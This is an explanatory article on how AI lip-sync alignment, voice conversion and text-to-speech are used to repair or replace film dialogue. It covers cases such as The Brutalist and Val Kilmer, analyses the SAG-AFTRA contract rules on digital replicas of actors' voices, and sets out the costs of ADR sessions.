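Suppose the only clue is how wide the mouth is open, from 0 for closed to 6 for wide open. The actor's mouth measures 0, 1, 6 and 2 in four frames of picture. The actor opened it sooner in the new recording, so the four slices of sound call for 0, 5, 6 and 2. The difference between a frame's number and a slice's number is d. Each cell below shows D, with d in brackets, and the route with the smallest total difference is in bold.

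| | Frame 1 (mouth 0) | Frame 2 (mouth 1) | Frame 3 (mouth 6) | Frame 4 (mouth 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slice 1 (needs 0) | **0 (0)** | **1 (1)** | 7 (6) | 9 (2) |
| Slice 2 (needs 5) | 5 (5) | 4 (4) | **2 (1)** | 5 (3) |
| Slice 3 (needs 6) | 11 (6) | 9 (5) | **2 (0)** | 6 (4) |
| Slice 4 (needs 2) | 13 (2) | 10 (1) | 6 (4) | **2 (0)** |

For slice 2 and frame 3, for example, d is 1 and the lowest neighbouring total is 1, at slice 1 and frame 2, so D is 2. To find the route, the software starts in the bottom right corner and steps back each time to the cell that supplied the minimum. This route holds the first slice for two frames, fits the second and third slices into frame 3, and leaves the last where it was. Its total is 2. Playing the recording unchanged would give a total of 4, since slice 2 would fall on a nearly closed mouth.

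A real system uses more detailed clues than mouth width. Halperin and colleagues took theirs from SyncNet, a network that other researchers had trained on videos of people talking. It turns a fifth of a second of video or sound into a list of numbers, and the two lists are similar when the sound matches the lips. The team also weighted the alignment so that the sound would fall slightly late more often than early. They then smoothed the alignment, because sudden changes of speed damage the voice, and stretched the sound without altering its pitch.

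The test used five people, each of whom had recorded the same two sentences twice. The software had to fit the second recording to the video of the first, with crowd or wind noise mixed in to imitate poor recording conditions on set. It was compared with the speech alignment feature in Adobe Audition, a sound editing program, which matches the new recording to the old sound without using the picture. The table gives the percentage of frames that were out of sync by more than viewers tolerate.

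| Method | Crowd noise as loud as the speech | Crowd noise 10 dB louder | Wind as loud as the speech | Wind 10 dB louder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shift for the whole line | 88.5 | 88.5 | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| Adobe Audition | 4.1 | 10.6 | 4.9 | 10.1 |
| Lips only | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Lips and original sound | 0.6 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 4.0 |

Noise doesn't affect the video, so the lips gave the same result at every noise level. In moderate noise they were about as good a guide as the old recording, and the two together were much better than either alone. When noise drowned out the speech, which is when a production most needs a new line, the old recording added almost nothing. The test was small, though, and the volunteers had spoken naturally. The results were scored against another automatic alignment, which the team checked by hand.

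The method works whether the line comes from an actor, a stand-in whose voice has been converted, or a text-to-speech program. It can't help when the words have changed, because stretching the audio won't make a "b" match a shot in which the actor's lips stay open.

### Reading the timing from the picture

Instead of generating a line and then bending it to fit, a text-to-speech system can take its timing from the video. Hu and colleagues built the first to do so, Neural Dubber, in 2021. It replaces the step that predicts how long each sound lasts. For each video frame the network compares the image of the mouth, v, with every phoneme in the script, p, and gives each phoneme a weight:

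weight of phoneme j in frame i = exp(s(i,j)) / Σₖ exp(s(i,k)), where s(i,j) = v(i) · p(j) / √d

Here d is the number of values in each list. The sum on the bottom runs over all the phonemes, so the weights in a frame add up to 1. If the script contains only the sounds "m" and "ah", and a frame with closed lips scores 2 against "m" and 0 against "ah", the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the speech generated for that frame will be mostly "m". As the mouth opens, the weight moves to "ah". In training, the developers also rewarded the network for taking the phonemes in order, since many sounds look alike on the lips.

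The network then copies each frame's result to the matching slices of the spectrogram. At 25 frames and 100 slices a second, each frame covers four slices. Because every slice is tied to a frame, the speech should stay in time with the mouth.

Neural Dubber can also generate a suitable voice from a picture of the speaker's face, but this would not help a film whose audience already knows the actor's voice. Hu and colleagues report that its speech was as good as that of leading text-to-speech systems of the time, and better synchronised. They trained it on about 29 hours of short BBC clips and about nine hours of one person's chemistry lectures, and a lecturer facing the camera is much easier to lip-read than an actor who turns away mid-sentence.

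### Hungarian vowels in *The Brutalist*

Films have mostly used voice conversion to alter part of a performance that the actor had already given. The best-documented case is Brady Corbet's *The Brutalist* (2024), about a Hungarian-Jewish architect who emigrates to the United States. Adrien Brody and Felicity Jones spoke some of their dialogue in Hungarian after months with a dialect coach. The film's editor, Dávid Jancsó, is a native speaker and wanted an accent that no Hungarian would question.

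Jancsó says in RedShark News' *Why Oscar contender The Brutalist was shot on VistaVision* that the team first brought Brody and Jones in for ADR on the difficult sounds, then tried completely re-recording the lines with other actors, but neither worked. Respeecher (2025), describing its own part in the film, says the ADR couldn't match the energy of Brody's original take.

The team then turned to Respeecher. Brody and Jones recorded their voices for the software, and Jancsó recorded his to supply the Hungarian pronunciation. The editors replaced individual sounds within the actors' lines. "Most of their Hungarian dialogue has a part of me talking in there," Jancsó said.

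When the interview set off an argument about whether the film deserved Oscars, Corbet replied that the performances were entirely the actors' own. He said that the sound team and Respeecher had manually refined "certain vowels and letters" and that nobody had touched the English dialogue. His account fits Jancsó's if the replaced sounds were short but frequent. But the two men emphasize different things, and they would give slightly different answers about whose voice is on the soundtrack.

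RedShark News reports that Brody and Jones were both fully on board. Amy Hume, a voice and accent coach who teaches at the University of Melbourne, also says in *When does an actor stop, and AI begin?* (2025) that they consented. Neither article quotes the actors.

The software saved the production editing time but not ADR sessions, which had already taken place and failed. Jancsó said that making the same replacements by hand in Pro Tools, the standard program for editing film sound, would have taken far too long for so much dialogue. The software also brought new people into the work. According to Respeecher (2026), the company's own "synthetic speech artists" listen to lines alongside the re-recording mixer and a native-speaking coach, and adjust them until the fixes stop drawing attention. RedShark News' *The Brutalist and the ongoing debate about the role of AI* cites the trade site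 Deadline's view that AI had created jobs on the film and eliminated none. However, a producer who now expects the method to work might skip ADR attempts next time, including the kind that employed other actors on this film.

### Singing in *Emilia Pérez*

In Jacques Audiard's musical *Emilia Pérez* (2024), Karla Sofía Gascón had to sing as the same character before and after a gender transition. According to the music producer interviewed in Awards Focus' *A song would change the script*, she worked with coaches for two years and sang in the film with Camille, the singer who co-wrote the songs, in her ear.

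At the Cannes festival in May 2024, Cyril Holtz, the re-recording mixer on *Emilia Pérez*, said the production had used Respeecher to extend Gascón's range by blending her voice with Camille's. His remarks resurfaced in January 2025 during the row over *The Brutalist*, according to The Nightly's *The Brutalist and Emilia Perez caught in AI usage quagmire*. Respeecher describes the job more modestly, as refining pitch and pronunciation. It names Camille as a collaborator on the songs but doesn't mention blending her voice with Gascón's. It also says its engineers trained several models to get the right vocal qualities and had to redo work as the songs changed.

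Netflix also interviewed Holtz. The interview does not mention AI, but in it he calls the songs "an intricate blend of multiple sources". The blended singing led to more ADR on this film, since Holtz says the team sometimes asked for retakes of spoken lines to match the tone of the songs.

Hume writes that the actors in both films gave their consent. She and RedShark News point out that mixing voices is older than these tools. Rami Malek won an Oscar for playing Freddie Mercury in *Bohemian Rhapsody* (2018), where the singing combined Queen's master tapes with the voices of the singer Marc Martel and Malek himself. Martel worked on that film as a performer, as Camille did on *Emilia Pérez*, but software can now give one singer's notes another singer's timbre.

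### Val Kilmer's voice

Val Kilmer lost his natural speaking voice after a 2014 throat cancer diagnosis and two tracheotomies, and he later had a software company recreate it. Accounts differ on how much *Top Gun: Maverick* (2022) used that voice. TheWrap's *Val Kilmer's Daughter Defends Late Actor's AI Film Performance* says that Sonantic made an AI voice to help with his short appearance in the film. Associated Press' *An AI-rendered Val Kilmer will posthumously appear in a new film* (2026) says only that the film digitally altered his voice. A recreated voice, unlike an altered recording, might not begin with Kilmer speaking on set.

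Kilmer died in April 2025. A year later he appeared in the trailer for an independent film, *As Deep as the Grave*, with his likeness and voice both generated by AI (Loreto, 2026, *Val Kilmer's posthumous AI performance debuts*). Kilmer had signed on to play a priest in the film but became too ill to shoot it. His estate gave permission and is being paid, and his daughter Mercedes has publicly defended the film. The filmmakers told the Associated Press that they had followed the rules of SAG-AFTRA, the US actors' union. If a performer did not give consent while alive, those rules require it from the performer's representatives or the union.

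The Associated Press does not say whether another actor performed the lines for conversion or software generated them from text. For people who work in ADR studios, this is the most important question about the film, because conversion would mean that someone acted the role of the priest, probably without the audience knowing who.

A living actor who would otherwise have replaced Kilmer may have lost a part because of the AI voice. Kilmer himself lost no ADR session, since he could not have recorded one in 2026.

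### Voice tools in editing programs

Editors can now try these tools without a specialist company. Version 20 of DaVinci Resolve, Blackmagic Design's editing program, added a Voice Convert tool. It applies a voice model to an existing recording and keeps the inflections, according to the feature list in Larry Jordan's *AI-Powered Features in DaVinci Resolve 20*. Digital Camera World's *Photo editing grabs headlines* reports that version 21, from 2026, added a Speech Generator, which reads typed text aloud and can copy the user's voice from a ten-second sample.

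Tépper's test dates from before version 21. He cloned his own voice in four products and had each clone read the same text:

| Product | Voice sample | Tépper's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | 56 minutes | Quite similar and recognisable |
| DaVinci Resolve | 56 minutes | Unrecognisable but usable for some projects |
| Descript | Short initial sample | Unrecognisable but usable for some projects |
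| FlexClip | 90 seconds | Unrecognisable and the most robotic |

Resolve took almost 24 hours to train the voice on a laptop. It had the same long sample as ElevenLabs, so the sample's length can't explain its poor result, but the way Tépper had to use it might. Resolve could not yet generate speech from text, so he made the line with another computer voice and converted that. The tool is designed to carry over a human performance, and this test had none. He also switched off "Tight Matching to Source", which he didn't need without a picture but which a film editor would probably leave on. The test also relied on one man judging his own voice by ear, and people are used to hearing their own voices from inside their heads.

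TechRadar's *DaVinci Resolve Studio 21 review* lists among the drawbacks that the Speech Generator "might be too good". The reviewer is praising the sound and worrying about misuse, but this is only one person's impression.

A generic computer voice is good enough for temporary lines in a rough cut, which editors have often recorded themselves, and for trying out a rewrite before anyone pays for a recording session. It won't replace the voice of a character the audience has heard for an hour.

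### Where AI voices still fail

Emotion is the clearest weakness of text-to-speech. Someone has to adjust settings or generate versions until the delivery works, which means doing part of the actor's job without the actor's skill. Voice conversion avoids this problem if the stand-in who performs the line can act. But the evidence for how faithfully it conveys emotion comes largely from Respeecher and its clients, who had an interest in praising the result.

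Shouting is hard for AI voices to reproduce because it changes more than volume. Pitch rises and more of the energy moves into higher frequencies, so turning up a calm recording doesn't make it sound like a shout. A model trained only on an actor's calm speech has no examples of that actor shouting. The performer can supply the force of the shout, but the software probably has to estimate the rest of the actor's shouting voice. Tépper's clones read a text aloud and Halperin's volunteers spoke naturally, so neither test covers screaming, sobbing or whispering.

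Overlapping speech makes lines hard to replace, even in ordinary ADR. When two actors talk over each other on set, each one's microphone also picks up the other. If the director later rewrites one actor's line, the old words remain faintly audible on the other actor's track. The editor has to remove them with cleaning tools, which do badly at separating one voice from another, or replace both lines. Voice conversion adds another problem because the software is designed for a single speaker, and a recording of two people at once gives it mixed sounds and mixed pitch. Productions can avoid this by having stand-ins record their parts separately, but then they lose the way actors interrupt and react to each other.

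A generated line also has to sound as if it was spoken in the room on screen. Speech generated from a clean voice sample sounds close and dry, so the mixer has to add echo and match the tone, as with a line from an ADR studio. Resolve's Dialogue Matcher, another tool in version 20, is designed to match tone, level and room between two clips automatically. It may shorten the job when there is a good production recording nearby to copy. A mixer would still have to adjust the result by ear when an actor walks from a hallway into a kitchen mid-sentence.

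## What the Hollywood studio contract lets producers do to an actor's voice

For most Hollywood films and scripted series, a production's right to repair or generate an actor's line depends on the TV/Theatrical agreement. SAG-AFTRA negotiates this agreement with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios and streamers. The first version with detailed AI rules came out of the 2023 actors' strike and ran from 9 November 2023 to 30 June 2026. The current version runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. It amends the earlier text, so most of the rules that apply to an actor's voice today date from 2023.

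The AI rules in SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023) begin with both sides acknowledging that producers have long used digital tools to replicate or alter performers' voices. Producers may continue to do so "consistent with their historical practices", a phrase they can cite whenever they use a new tool for a task they already did with older ones. They can't avoid the rules by outsourcing the work to a company such as Respeecher.

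### Two kinds of digital replica

An employment-based digital replica is a digital copy of a performer's voice or likeness that a producer makes in connection with hiring them for a film or programme. Under the 2023 definition, the performer had to physically take part in making the copy, for example by standing in a scanner. The copy also had to be intended to portray the performer in pictures or sound in which they "did not actually perform".

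An independently created digital replica is a copy of a recognisable performer whom the producer hasn't hired for the role. It must give the clear impression of being that person, by voice, looks or both, while playing a character. In its 2024 member bulletin *A.I. Digital Replicas*, SAG-AFTRA gives the example of a replica that a performer owns and licenses to a producer, and tells members that the rules on replicas cover voices as well as faces.

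A producer needs a performer's consent to make an employment-based replica and separate consent to use it. The producer normally has to give 48 hours' notice of the session that makes the replica, and the performer consents by signing or initialing a conspicuous clause. The performer usually gets a day's pay for a session on a day with no other work. To use the replica in a new sound track, the producer needs consent to a "reasonably specific description" of the use. The performer can also give this consent in the employment contract, so a producer may ask for it before shooting starts. To use the replica in another film, the producer must get new consent and negotiate separately. The producer can't get that consent when hiring the performer, except for named groups of films such as a trilogy.

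To use the replica in the same film, the producer estimates how many production days the performer would have needed to do the scenes in person and pays for those days, plus any residuals the performer would have earned. This works for a scene that nobody shot, but it fits ADR badly because ADR takes place after the production days are over.

The producer also owes nothing for using a replica in a scene that the performer did in person. In the contract's example, the crew records an actor in the front seat of a car, and the producer uses a replica to move the actor to the back seat. A producer could similarly argue that an actor who shot a kitchen scene earns nothing when a clone speaks an extra line in it. Actors also get no extra payment if their existing pay would have covered the work, or if they are on Schedule F, the part of the contract for actors on a large flat fee per film. For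 a single replaced line, the right to refuse may therefore help an actor more than the payment rules, because an actor whose consent the producer needs can ask for money or offer to come in and record the line.

A footnote excludes some uses, including scenes in which the performer isn't recognisable, such as when the character is masked. It leaves open whether a familiar voice makes a masked actor recognisable, which could matter a lot to an actor who wears a helmet for a whole role.

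### Altering a performance the actor has given

A digital alteration is a change to pictures or sound that the performer has already recorded. The producer also needs consent for this, again with a reasonably specific description. But under the rules for both alterations and employment-based replicas, the producer needs no consent if the sound track remains "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded".

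The negotiators did not define "substantially", and "and/or" makes the test hard to apply. For example, the script might have "I never loved you", but the actor says "I never liked you" and the director keeps it. If the director later wants "loved", a cloned "loved" would match the script but not the performance. If matching the script is enough, the producer can make the change without the actor's agreement. If the line has to match the performance too, the producer needs that agreement, unless one word is too small a change to count.

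An actor who thinks a producer has broken these rules can take the claim to arbitration, but the arbitrator can only award money and can't make the producer take the line out of the film. A producer who considers a change exempt has no duty under these clauses to tell the actor, who may learn of it only by watching the finished film.

### Paragraph C

Paragraph C of the 2023 text lists changes that need no consent, whether the producer makes them by altering a recording or by using an employment-based replica. It doesn't apply to independently created replicas. For sound, the list includes:

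- noise reduction and changes to clarity, pitch, tone, timing, speed or continuity
- added sound effects or filters
- changes to satisfy "standards and practices", the content rules of broadcasters, or to obtain a different rating
- "an adjustment in dialogue or narration or other similar purposes"
- adapting the performer's voice or lip movements to a foreign language
- changes to dialogue that a producer needs to make to sell the film in a particular market
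- any situation in which other parts of the contract already allow dubbing or the use of a double.

Two footnotes narrow the third item. A change for standards and practices has to meet stricter standards, and a change for ratings has to open the film to a wider audience. The contract's example of the market rule is an in-flight version in which the producer replaces dialogue about an air crash.

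SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101*, a guide for members, explains that these exceptions let producers "fix it in post". It describes the changes that need no consent as minor, but Paragraph C doesn't limit an "adjustment in dialogue" to minor changes. That phrase is especially important to ADR because much of ADR consists of adjusting dialogue after the shoot.

### What changed in July 2026

The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the main changes for people who represent actors.

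"Scripted" now refers only to a script that the performer received by the last day they performed the scene. If an actress shoots a scene on 3 March and reshoots it on 10 June, pages she received on 1 June count as scripted, but pages written in July do not. Previously, a producer could revise the script after the shoot and argue that a generated line was "as scripted".

The new agreement also covers replicas that a producer makes from material recorded during the shoot, without scanning the performer. This closes a gap that especially affected voices, because a production can clone an actor's voice from dialogue recorded on set, with no separate session. Under the 2023 agreement, it was debatable whether the actor had physically participated in making such a clone. If not, the clone wasn't an employment-based replica, and it couldn't be an independently created one either, because the producer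 had hired the actor for the role. The Association of Talent Agents describes the change in terms of photography, but the rule it reports applies to any replica made without the performer's physical participation, which should include a clone made from production sound.

The producer must now pay at least the day performer rate, the minimum for a day's acting, for an independently created replica. The performer also receives residuals if a human would have earned them for the same performance. In 2023 there was no minimum, and the performer had to negotiate the fee.

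Producers can use a replica to dub a performance into another language without the performer's consent, but they will need consent for films that begin principal photography, the main shoot, on or after 1 July 2027.

The last large change concerns Synthetics, AI-made performers that seem human but aren't recognisable as any particular person. In 2023 producers agreed only to notify the union and bargain if they wanted to use one in a human role. They have now agreed to a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and that they don't intend to use a Synthetic in place of a human unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. The producer also has to show that value over a digital replica of a real actor. If a producer breaks these terms, the union can seek damages greater than the pay a human would have earned.

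Producers must also restrict access to replicas and have a business reason to scan someone, although they don't have to volunteer that reason. During a strike, they may not use a replica if the use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work. Under the old rules, according to the union's 2024 bulletin, a producer could continue a use the actor had agreed to before the strike. The new ban doesn't seem to cover changes that need no consent, so a studio could presumably still use paragraph C to finish a film's dialogue while its actors were on strike.

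Apart from the dubbing rule, the Association of Talent Agents lists no change to paragraph C. Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, the employment law firm's account of the 2026 memorandum, reports extensive revisions to the replica rules and doesn't mention paragraph C. This is only moderate evidence that the rest of the list survived, since the agents' document is an excerpt that refers readers to a fuller summary and the law firm's account is brief. But the phrase "an adjustment in dialogue" probably still stands, because a change to it would have been a gain worth advertising to agents and members.

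### Seven changes to a voice

The table applies the rules to seven common jobs, assuming the rest of paragraph C is unchanged. In the first six, the producer has hired the actor for the film.

| Change | Under the 2023 agreement | Under the 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic noise removed | No consent | No consent |
| One word swapped | Probably no consent | Probably no consent |
| Accent corrected | Depends on how much changes | Depends on how much changes |
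| Swearing softened for a rating | No consent | No consent |
| New plot line written after the shoot | Unclear | Consent, unless it is "an adjustment in dialogue" |
| Dub in the actor's cloned voice | No consent | Consent if the main shoot begins on or after 1 July 2027 |
| Generic AI crowd voice | Notice and bargaining, if it is a Synthetic | The same, plus "significant additional value" |

Removing traffic noise is the easiest case, because Paragraph C lists noise reduction as a permitted purpose and the line stays as the actor performed it. The list doesn't specify methods, so a generative tool that rebuilds the whole line to remove the traffic seems to qualify too. An actor could object if the rebuilt voice no longer sounded like his own, or if the software had turned "pill" into "bill". He would have to argue that the sound was no longer substantially as recorded, or that the tool had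 gone beyond noise reduction. The contract doesn't define how similar the voice must remain.

Changing one word usually falls under two exceptions. If the filmmakers rename Sarah as Anna, a cloned "Anna" leaves the line substantially as performed and is a clear example of an adjustment in dialogue. The new definition of "scripted" doesn't prevent the change, because the producer can rely on the performance and on paragraph C. But one word can also turn "I killed him" into "I never killed him", and the contract has no word count or test of meaning. An arbitrator could reasonably decide that a reversed confession is not substantially what the actor performed, leaving the producer to rely on paragraph C alone.

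The contract's list of exempt changes doesn't include correcting an accent. The nearest entry is "pitch or tone", but in sound work tone usually means the balance of high and low frequencies rather than pronunciation. A producer who repaired a few Hungarian vowels, as the team on *The Brutalist* did, could argue that the performance remained substantially the same. That argument would be harder to make if the repairs ran through most of an actor's lines. A producer might also cite the exemption for adapting a voice to a foreign language, but it appears alongside lip movements and was probably meant for dubbing. A studio that wanted to change the accent of an entire role, as with Jodie Foster's in *Elysium*, would almost certainly need consent to do it with software. Using another person's pronunciation to convert the voice raises a further doubt, because paragraph C is also subject to the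 contract's other rules on dubbing and doubles.

A producer can soften a swear word to reach a wider audience without the actor's consent, even if a clone of the actor's voice says the milder word. This exemption doesn't cover adding swearing to get a more adult rating, because a footnote rules that out. For a television version, the exemption likewise covers changes to meet stricter standards but not looser ones. In an ADR session, an actor can suggest a different word or refuse to say a silly one, but under paragraph C the producer can make the change without giving the actor that chance.

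The 2026 negotiations changed the rules most for new lines that explain the plot. Suppose test audiences didn't understand how the detective knew the address, and the director wants her to say, over a shot of the back of her head, "Your brother told me where you live." The actor never received this line, so it no longer counts as "scripted", and she never performed or recorded it. The producer therefore needs her consent to generate it with a clone of her voice, unless it counts as an adjustment in dialogue.

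The union has the stronger argument that the exemption does not cover new lines. A new line is an addition, while "adjustment" suggests that something was there to adjust, and the words around it, such as noise reduction and timing, describe finishing work. The producer can respond that the exemption has no size limit and that filmmakers have always used post-production to change what characters say. The same paragraph also allows a producer to replace a conversation about an air crash, which is a change of substance. But that example comes from a separate sentence about sales to particular markets, which the negotiators would hardly have needed if any change to dialogue was already exempt. And if paragraph C allowed new plot lines, the 2026 definition of "scripted" would have very little effect. An arbitrator is unlikely to favour a reading that makes a clause the two sides had just negotiated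 nearly useless.

Producers still have some ways around the new definition. It refers to a script the performer received, which need not be the final one, so a line from an early draft might count as scripted even if the director cut it before the shoot. An actor who gets new pages at an ADR session may also have "performed the scene" again on that date, which would make those pages count. A producer can also ask for consent in the original employment contract. It seems hard to give a reasonably specific description of a line that nobody has written yet, but a producer could try a clause such as "short additions to clarify the plot". It is unclear whether that would be specific enough.

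Under the new rule, a producer needs the original actor's consent to dub a film in a clone of the actor's voice if principal photography begins on or after 1 July 2027. Films that begin shooting earlier can be dubbed this way without consent, even if the dub is made in 2029. Because the rule concerns the use of a replica, it should also cover a dubbing actor's performance that software has converted into the star's voice. It is less clear whether the rule covers visual dubbing. If a Spanish actor records the dialogue in his own voice and software only reshapes the star's lips to match, the producer may still be able to rely on the older exemption for lip movements. The rule gives no say to dubbing actors whom a clone replaces, since only the original actor's consent is required.

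A generic AI crowd voice doesn't sound like any identifiable person, so it isn't a replica and the exemptions in paragraph C aren't relevant. It might be a Synthetic, which is defined as an asset that gives the clear impression of being a human performer, in a role for which the producer has hired no one, and that no natural person has voiced. A clear shout of "Stop that man!" from an unseen bystander arguably meets this definition. Thirty overlapping murmurs in a restaurant are harder to describe as a performer in a human role, and a producer could call them a sound effect. The negotiators seem to have had visible characters in mind, since the 2023 text covers eyes, noses, mouths and ears in detail but has no equivalent passage on voices.

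An asset counts as a Synthetic only if no natural person voices it. If one actor records a few lines and software converts them into twenty different voices, a person has voiced each of them, so none would be a Synthetic. The producer would then have no duty under these clauses to notify the union or show significant additional value. Background actors on screen have more protection. According to the union's guide for members, a background actor is entitled to be upgraded to a day performer if a producer alters his lips to make him appear to speak and adds dialogue.

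Generic voices also come from models trained on recorded speech. Since 2026, a producer who sells an outside company a licence to train a public AI system on performances must notify the union and discuss the licence if the union asks. The Association of Talent Agents mentions no right for individual performers to refuse.

### The arguments over the two deals

In the Los Angeles Times article *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections* (2023), the union's leaders argued that it was better to get some language into the 2023 contract and return to it later, because without any language "there's nowhere to start to build". The definition of "scripted" is a fair example of this approach working, since the 2026 negotiators only had to tighten a word already in the contract.

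Critics at the time focused on Synthetics. Those who spoke to Prism, in an article Truthdig also ran as *SAG-AFTRA's New Contract Falls Short on AI*, worried most about the sections on generative AI. The actress Justine Bateman had advised the union to define a performer of human characters as a human being. In KCRW's *Inside the SAG-AFTRA's contract's AI language*, she complained that writers and directors had won such definitions for their professions but actors had not. In the same piece, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, defended the agreement as the best deal possible.

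The issue came back in 2026, after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood attracted wide publicity. The union was expected to ask for a "Tilly Tax", under which a producer who used a Synthetic would pay the union what a human would have earned. Two studio sources told TheWrap (*SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*) that the AMPTP would not consider it, because the studios saw the use of synthetic performers as still hypothetical. Studios have generally resisted writing rules for technology that has no established pattern of use, and this contributed to the 2023 deadlock. Their position has some merit, since a rule written too early can fix the wrong definition for years. It is much weaker for altered and cloned voices, which film-makers were already using when the talks began.

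Crabtree-Ireland argues that the compromise will deter producers even though it doesn't ban anything. A producer who wants a Synthetic has to bargain and perhaps go to arbitration, which Crabtree-Ireland expects to take about a month, and productions have locations and crews to schedule. The comparison with a digital replica also helps the union, because a producer who says a stunt is too dangerous for an actor has to explain why a replica of an actor, who would have consent rights and pay, wouldn't do. He told TheWrap that members who are unsure about AI should remember that the companies are probably unsure too, and that this will hold the companies back.

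This argument depends on the uncertainty hurting producers more than performers. The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", and members who opposed the deal, according to RedShark News' *No more strikes?*, expect studios to test its limits. The studios also promise only that they "do not intend" to do something, which is weaker than a prohibition, though the union can arbitrate if they break the promise. A month's delay and an unpredictable award are serious risks for a film's leading role, but a producer who needs a few crowd voices near the end of the sound mix may simply decide that the clause doesn't apply.

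The contract's length caused a separate dispute, because studio contracts usually last three years and this one lasts four. RedShark News reports that after the 2023 strikes, the AMPTP made a longer period of labour peace its first priority with all the unions. SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) confirms that the studios proposed the fourth year, and the union says it agreed only after they made it worthwhile. Critics answered that AI is changing too quickly for a four-year deal, and that the union can't strike over it until 2030. The rapid improvement in voice tools supports their concern about the pace of change. If an arbitrator reads "an adjustment in dialogue" broadly in 2027, the union will have to accept that reading for three years unless it can persuade the studios to change it without the threat of a strike.

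The two sides bargained from 9 February to 15 March 2026 and again from 27 April to 2 May (AMPTP, *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review*, 2026). Members ratified the agreement on 4 June by 91.42 per cent to 8.58, on a turnout of 19.25 per cent (TheWrap, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*). In 2023 the vote was 78.33 per cent to 21.67, and SAG-AFTRA reported a turnout of 38.15 per cent. The share of eligible members who voted yes therefore fell from about 30 per cent to under 18.

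Turnout may have been low because members expected the contract to pass, not because they disliked its terms. Dalton (2026), in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, notes that ratification was widely expected and that a walkout never seemed likely. Members voted on a single package that also included pay rises and the merger of two pension plans, so the result can't show how many supported the AI rules.

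## What an ADR session costs and when a tool removes it

Even where the studio contract lets a producer repair or generate a line without asking the actor, doing so pays only if it costs less than bringing the actor back. The bill for a session covers the actor, the room, the crew and the work of scheduling them all before the final mix.

### What the actor earns for coming back

The minimum pay for a day's acting has been $1,283 since 1 July 2026, according to AMPTP's *2026-30 SAG-AFTRA Agreement Wage Tables*. The producer also pays into the union's pension and health plans. That contribution rose to 22 per cent of the actor's pay on 6 September, according to *2026 SAG-AFTRA Basic & TV MOA* (2026), a guide from the payroll company GreenSlate. A day at the minimum therefore costs the producer about $1,565.

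An actor who returns only to record dialogue usually earns half a day's pay. Under the basic agreement (SAG-AFTRA, 2014), a producer can recall an actor for looping after the main shoot at that rate if the session lasts no more than four hours. A longer session costs a full day's pay. The minimum for a short session is therefore about $642, or $783 with contributions. The union's separate television agreement (SAG-AFTRA, 2014) has the same rule. The two sides have since amended both agreements, but GreenSlate's summary of the 2026 changes lists none to looping pay, so the half-day rule probably still applies.

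Half a day's pay is based on the actor's own rate for the film, so an actor hired at $4,000 a day gets $2,000. For an actor on the weekly minimum of $4,456, the contract counts a day as a fifth of a week. A short session therefore pays about $446, less than a day performer gets. *SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract Updates (2026)* (SAGindie, 2026) lists lower minimums for low-budget films, from $257 to $834 a day. If the half-day rule carries over to those films, the cheapest recall costs about $157 with contributions.

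The actor isn't paid for the weeks between the shoot and the session. Normally a producer has to pay actors for some of the days between their working days, but SAG-AFTRA's *Consecutive Employment* lists looping among the exceptions. The actor is held to the original rate for only four months after their employment ends, or six months for cinema films, pilots and long television films. After that, the actor can presumably ask for more. Walter Murch's example of an actor returning six or eight months after shooting a scene is around that limit. The limit is counted from the end of the actor's own work, not the end of the shoot, so it can expire first for someone who worked only one day in the first week.

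Night work and travel can raise the fee. Television actors called in only for ADR get 10 per cent more for hours after 8 p.m., unless the session is at night to suit them. At the minimum rate, that adds only about $15 an hour. Travel adds much more. In the contract's example, a Los Angeles actor is in San Francisco when the producer recalls him for retakes. He works from 11 a.m. to 2 p.m. and gets a full day's pay plus the air fare. The travel rules also cover looping, so a three-hour ADR call with the same travel would presumably cost a full day's pay too.

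SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023) raised these minimum fees by 7, 4 and 3.5 per cent in three steps, and the 2026 agreement added 3 per cent in July. A recall at the minimum now costs about 19 per cent more in wages than it did just before the 2023 deal, and three more rises of 3 per cent each are due by July 2029.

### When the producer has already paid

For some actors, producers pay no separate looping fee that a tool could save. A day performer who earns $5,000 or more a day can agree, by initialling a separate contract clause, to include one looping day in their pay. The television agreement also lets producers pay in advance for looping by better-paid weekly actors, and exempts the highly paid actors on Schedule F from its general ban on guaranteeing looping in the contract. The thresholds are from 2014 and may have changed.

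An actor who is still on salary is a similar case. If a series actor records ADR between scenes, the producer is already paying for that day, so the session adds to the wage bill only if it causes overtime.

The most expensive actors therefore often have their first session already paid for. If a cleaning tool makes that session unnecessary, the producer avoids booking a room and scheduling the session but still pays the fee, and the actor gets a free day.

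### The room and the crew

Respeecher's *The Real Cost of ADR Sessions (and How to Avoid Them)* (2026) lists the price of an ADR room as $150 to $500 an hour, with a typical Los Angeles room at $150 to $300. Respeecher sells a substitute for these sessions, so it has an interest in making them look expensive. The article also contradicts itself on whether the hourly rate includes the engineer.

*Rate Card 2025* (2025), from the studio Bleach Productions, lists voice recording to picture at £120 an hour or £750 a day, and recording someone at a remote location at £160 an hour. At an assumed $1.30 to the pound, the hourly prices are about $156 and $208, near the bottom of Respeecher's range. Bleach lists the service as voice-over, but the work is similar because a person speaks in time with a picture. These prices suggest that the low end of the range is realistic, but one studio can't show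 what the most expensive ones charge.

Booking the room for a day costs the same as just over six hours at the hourly rate, which is one reason to bring in several actors on the same day. If a tool removes one actor from a full day, the price of the room doesn't change.

The British union Prospect's *Post Sound Rate Card 2025-2026* lists a minimum of £54 an hour for an ADR recordist, and 50% more after 6 p.m. and at weekends. An ADR supervisor's minimum ranges from £280 a day on films with budgets under £1 million to £535 on those between £30 million and £50 million. The supervisor works with every actor, so the cost of that day is spread across them all.

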